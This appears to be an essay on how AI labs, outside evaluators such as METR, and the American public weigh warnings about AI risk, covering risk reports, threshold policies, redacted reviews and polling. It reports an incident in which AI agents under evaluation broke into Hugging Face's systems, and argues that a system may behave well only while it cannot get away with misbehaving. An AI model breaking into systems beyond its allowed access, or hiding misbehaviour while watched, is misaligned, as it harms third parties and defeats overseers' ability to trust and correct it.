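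By August the models did so well on the most useful tests that the tests could no longer show improvement. Anthropic rated the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, calls this rating unchanged but stated with less conviction, though by METR's account the rating had risen since February. Wishful thinking would produce a rating that barely moves while the evidence for it is replaced. But METR, which had no shares to protect, also judged the July models' risk to be low, so the conclusion had better support than Anthropic's own argument gave it.

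### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) gives the reasons. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. An internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and although the new model scored above that trend, Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

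In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts went to different audiences. The October report was a safety document, in which a speed-up would be a reason for concern, while in an interview about faster releases it sounds like success. The bargaining view predicts this kind of difference, and AT&T's engineers and president differed in a similar way between 1917 and 1929.

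But both accounts may be honest. Google released newer models between October and the interview, so the facts could have changed. AI may also help a lab release models more often without increasing how much they improve each year. The October report covered yearly improvement, and Kavukcuoglu may have meant the pace of releases. Google could settle this by repeating October's measurements on its latest models and publishing the result. If the index were still rising at the old rate, Kavukcuoglu's remark would look like salesmanship. If it were rising faster, people would want to know how long after the October report the change began.

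### OpenAI's "warning shot"

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

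OpenAI acknowledged the risk when it called the break-in a warning shot. But a warning shot misses, and these agents got into another company's systems. The phrase also emphasizes what everyone should learn for the future, whereas California's word "foreseeable" concerns what OpenAI knew before July.

The public cannot yet compare OpenAI's private expectations with its statements. The lawsuit may change that, because each side in an American civil case can demand the other's records. Historians found AT&T's private projection decades too late for the operators to use it, and a court case could reveal OpenAI's much sooner. A lawsuit also gives any company a reason to describe its next incident more blandly, so calmer language from OpenAI from now on would be poor evidence that its systems have become safer.

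OpenAI's rules are a better guide to whether it saw the July incident as a warning. If it did, its evaluations should now run under tighter limits, even where this makes them slower or less realistic. METR, which is not a party to the lawsuit, published its own investigation of the incident.

### Do thresholds keep a company honest?

A threshold should protect a company from motivated reasoning because its staff choose the test before they know the result. Little and Nunnari found a similar effect with ballot propositions, where people who read the evidence before learning which side they had to argue were less swayed by that side. A company that writes "we will act at twice the normal speed" while the speed is still normal has no particular preference about where to set the threshold.

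The protection is incomplete, because the company still judges whether it has reached the threshold. Suppose an index of capability used to rise by 10 points in an ordinary year and by 13 in the best year before AI helped much, and now rises by 22. Progress is 2.2 times the ordinary rate but only 1.7 times the best one, so whether the company has reached the threshold can depend on the baseline. Anthropic's policy requires the company to compare its progress with the fastest sustained progress as well as with what it would expect without AI's help, which makes the threshold harder to reach. METR noticed a related problem, which is that Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025 that could make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

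A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records changes since February to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A change made just before a company reaches a threshold deserves suspicion, but some changes are improvements. The July policy explicitly covers a large speed-up short of full automation, which METR had said was missing from the February argument. Anthropic declared the research threshold met four months after that policy took effect, so if the company had rewritten the policy to escape the obligations, it did not succeed.

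A harder problem is deciding how much should depend on a threshold. If crossing it meant halting development, everyone involved would have a strong motive to find that the company had not crossed it. A judgement that leads mainly to more monitoring and more reports is likelier to be honest, but it matters less. The best remedy is to let someone other than the company decide whether it has reached the threshold.

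### Outside evaluators

METR comes closest to that role. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessments, but several companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for research.

The independence of a review depends on its terms. Anthropic could veto publication of a review of the misalignment section of its August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.) The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected later work to run under different terms.

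METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made. The report says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

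This is still far more than the telephone operators had. No outsider read Gherardi's memorandum and told them that the public version left something out. METR did so for Anthropic's August report within three months. Anthropic has not punished criticism so far, and it invited METR back with greater access after METR criticised it in May. But these reviews need the company's permission, and a company that disliked METR's findings could decline the next one. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not need the company's consent. Legislators could then see the redacted evidence, including the forecasts behind the November decision, without publishing it for rivals to use.

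### People inside who warn

Some of the loudest warnings have come from people who profit from AI. In June 2026 Anthropic's research arm warned that people might lose control of AI that builds its successors, and argued that the world should keep open the option to slow or pause development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, even though the company was about to sell shares. His call suggests that money alone does not decide what people at AI companies believe.

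Anthropic gives up less by making these warnings than it seems to, because it will not slow down on its own. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, bringing evaluators into the company is the only part of Amodei's proposal that Anthropic will carry out without the rest of the industry. That may be reasonable, since a company that stopped alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But a call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of how worried a company is if the company continues at full speed.

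An employee who gives something up provides better evidence. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI did not say until later that it would let him keep them.

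## How the public reads warnings about AI

Kokotajlo showed that he meant his warning by putting most of his family's wealth at risk. People who tell a pollster that AI is dangerous take no such risk, so polls are a better guide to what they think than to what they would give up.

### How worried, and about what

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. In each one, more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser left out the many polls that anyone can join online, because they can be badly wrong. One of them found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample.

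Wording matters a great deal when the subject is human extinction:

| Poll (2026) | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | A "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| The Argument (a magazine), May and June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

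All three results can be right. A homeowner who puts the chance of a serious fire at 5% may still be concerned enough to buy insurance. Similarly, the 73% doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

People worry more about familiar harms. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

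In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, a gap of only 8 points. This supports the suspicion that wording explains much of the wider gap, in polls about jobs, between the risk people see for others and for themselves, though the ABC questions were about AI in general, not work.

Concern about AI varies a lot between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea were. A year later Pew asked about jobs in 37 countries, and the United States was the third most pessimistic, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). *AI becomes a top global concern* (Zhang and Johnson) describes a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First,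 a British research firm. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most hopeful. Richer countries tend to worry more, perhaps because their office workers have more to lose, but South Korea is rich and fairly unconcerned.

### More worried than the experts

The public is more worried about AI than experts are, which is evidence against the idea that people generally believe whatever comforts them. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

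Wishful thinking can explain this if AI experts and the public want different things. Experts have careers in the field, so they gain if it goes well. Most of the public has no such stake. Quinnipiac's September poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some may even welcome bad news about AI. Another possible explanation is that the experts know more.

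The evidence on ordinary users doesn't settle whether knowing AI better makes people less worried about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, against 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Heavy users may know more about AI, or people who dislike it may avoid it. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that daily users were almost as likely as everyone else to call themselves worried (48% against 50%). Daily users also judged the accuracy of 12 statements about AI about as well as the whole sample did (49% right against 48%), although 82% of them said they understood the basics. The Rutgers sample was not random, so small differences in it mean little. Greater use also didn't go with optimism across age groups, since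 Annenberg's respondents under 30 used AI more than those over 65 and were more negative about it (47% against 30%).

Many experts also worry about extinction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Grace led, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The same person can expect AI to do good on the whole and still think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster. So the public and the experts disagree more clearly about the likely outcome than about the risk of disaster.

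### Do events change minds?

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The rise between 2021 and 2023 is the largest recorded change in American opinion on AI. Pew reworded its question slightly after 2021, but probably not enough to account for 15 points.

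Answers to other poll questions shifted later. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good overall rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, and a wave of warnings about out-of-control AI agents came in September. At the end of September Quinnipiac asked its question again, and 53% expected more harm than good, two points lower than in March, a change within the margin of error.

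This is weak evidence that people ignored the news. An AI agent breaking into a software company changes nothing in most people's daily lives, so a question about daily life is a poor way to detect their reaction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll about a week before Quinnipiac's results, suggests that some worries did grow. YouGov also recruits its panel differently from Quinnipiac, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* warns that long-running, comparable surveys about AI are rare.

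Comparing polls from before and after the July break-in can mislead. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September poll in which the figure was 64%. The drop is more likely due to differences in the two organisations' samples and methods than to the break-in calming people down.

A panel avoids the problem by asking the same people the same question twice. Annenberg's had two waves in 2026, with 1,241 people in both, though the second ended on 19 July, too early to catch the reaction to the break-in:

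| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% |

Only the last change is too large to be due to chance. If the second wave and a third had both included a question about losing control of AI, they would have given much better evidence about July than any of the polls above.

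Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from everything else in the news. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Some headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, some described present harms such as bias, and some described benefits. People who read about the threat to humanity became more concerned about it, and no less concerned about present harms. These results show that warnings can affect people for the length of a survey, but not whether the effect lasts or would persist if a politician called the warning false.

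### Party

That last question has become important in the United States, where President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but that the two parties were level by 2025. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

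The Rutgers survey shows that an average can stay steady during such a reversal. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall share barely moved from 46%.

Republicans and Democrats may both be reasoning correctly, even though moving in opposite directions after the same events makes them look biased. Tappin and colleagues make this point about politics, and it applies here because the two groups have different views of who is reliable. A Republican who trusts the president has a reason to discount a warning that the president denies, and a Democrat who distrusts him has a reason to take it more seriously. The timing also points to the change of government in January 2025 more than to any development in AI.

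Democrats and Republicans still agree on much of what should be done. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Quinnipiac found that 86% of all adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

### Worry and votes

In 1930 more than 1.7 million people mailed in the musicians' union's coupon against recorded music, but talkies kept playing to full cinemas. Supporting AI safety standards in a poll takes even less effort than mailing a coupon, so poll results may be a poor guide to how people will act.

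*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that voters who expected AI to cause human extinction rarely treated it as a top issue. Among 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did. About one in fourteen of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore named AI, compared with about one in eighteen of the others (4 of the remaining 73%). With rounding, there may be no difference between the two groups.

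Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives, and compares it with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far, which gives Jain's view some support.

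People can use AI and still sincerely worry about it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). One person giving up chatbots doesn't make anyone safer from extinction, so someone who fears it has little reason to stop.

Data centres are different because neighbours can block them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure about them, with CNBC counting 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

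Annenberg's panel supports taking people's stated reasons for opposing data centres at face value. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points in four months, while views of AI itself did not change. Among heavy users of AI, 60% were opposed, compared with 64% of people who never used it, though the two groups disagreed sharply about AI's effect on the country. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an early 2026 poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their main concern and 21% named job loss. Only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy bills.

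Still, campaigners choose arguments for their audience. A town council can do something about water and very little about rogue AI, so a resident who fears both has good reason to talk about water. The votes are good evidence that people will act against harm they expect in their own neighborhood, but poor evidence of whether they take warnings of catastrophe seriously.

### "They said that about radiologists"

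People who doubt warnings about AI often reply that experts have raised false alarms before, and their favourite example is Geoffrey Hinton. In December 2024 he told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. Critics respond by citing his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, a profession that is now larger and better paid.

It is partly fair to judge Hinton's warnings about AI by the 2016 forecast about radiologists. A forecaster's record is evidence, and this forecast was confident and public. Hinton underestimated how long software takes to get from reading one kind of image well to doing a whole job, and someone who made that mistake in medicine could easily expect dangerous AI too early. A listener who knows about the 2016 forecast should probably add some years to Hinton's dates.

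Suppose a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and would normally consider a leading expert's warning four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The warning raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. If the listener gives Hinton's warnings half that weight because of the radiology forecast, the odds become 2:19, or about 10%. If the listener ignores Hinton altogether, the estimate goes back to 5%. It shouldn't go lower, because a failed forecast can be a reason to ignore a warning but is not evidence of safety, unless the forecaster is so bad that the opposite of what they predict usually happens.

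The failure of the 2016 radiology forecast is a much weaker argument when people use it to dismiss the danger of AI. The forecast failed mostly for reasons particular to radiology, such as the growth in scans and the rules on who must sign a reading, which have no bearing on whether people can keep control of a very capable AI system. Slow adoption might also limit the danger, since institutions that are slow to trust a system give it less power to do damage. But AI companies use their own systems for research without waiting for a hospital or an insurer.

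The critics have also picked one forecast from Hinton's long record. He worked on neural networks for decades when most AI researchers thought them a dead end, and he was right. Reassuring forecasts have also failed. Baker was too calm about telephone operators, the translators' federation about post-editing, and Greenblatt about the pace of AI research. A fair critic who counts failed forecasts would therefore give less weight to the next calm one too.

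A broader version of the argument is that people have always predicted disaster from new machines and humanity is still here. But anyone alive to check the record would find no extinctions, even if some of the machines had been dangerous. If ten past technologies had each carried an independent 5% chance of wiping everyone out, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60% (0.95^10). The record is much more informative about smaller disasters, because they leave people alive to count them.

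### When a reassurance can be wrong only once

People could check the four occupations' reassurances in a way they can't check a reassurance about catastrophe. The census showed what had happened to operators within a decade of a cutover, and the New York printers could see what tape machines did in other cities before they voted on the machines. When a reassurance proved wrong, people could repair some of the harm, for instance by guaranteeing the printers' jobs or finding new work for displaced operators. The repair was often poor, and it came too late for a compositor of fifty, but the trade, the town or the country got another chance.

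The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that threats of human extinction leave "no opportunity to learn from errors". A claim about jobs that is right nineteen times in twenty is excellent by the standards of any of these trades, but that accuracy would be appalling for a claim that a new AI system won't kill everyone. Operators in Lowell had more than fourteen years to see what the dial had done to women like themselves in Lawrence. If people lost control of AI everywhere at once, nobody would have the chance to learn from what had happened somewhere else.

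This limits what can be learned from the occupations. People who believed mistaken reassurances about machines survived and left records, so historians can study which reassurances failed. They could not do the same for reassurances about extinction, because no one would be left to study the ones that failed.

The usual reply is that smaller failures would come before a catastrophe. AI systems too weak to do great harm already misbehave in tests and occasionally outside them, and engineers can learn from each case, much as airlines learn from near misses. The July break-in did limited damage, and afterwards METR could publish how the agents had worked together. Most of the dangers Americans rate highest, such as hacking and job loss, also appear on a small scale first. The reply seems right to me for these dangers, and "no second trial" is an exaggeration.

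The argument that small failures will give warning of large ones is less convincing for loss of control, because a small failure is useful only if it resembles the large one. A system may behave well because it cannot yet get away with behaving badly. If so, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a more capable successor would behave. Similarly, bank tellers' steady employment alongside cash machines was a poor guide to how phones would affect their jobs.

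Somebody also has to act on the small failures. The public's general view of AI barely changed after the July break-in, as far as Quinnipiac could measure.
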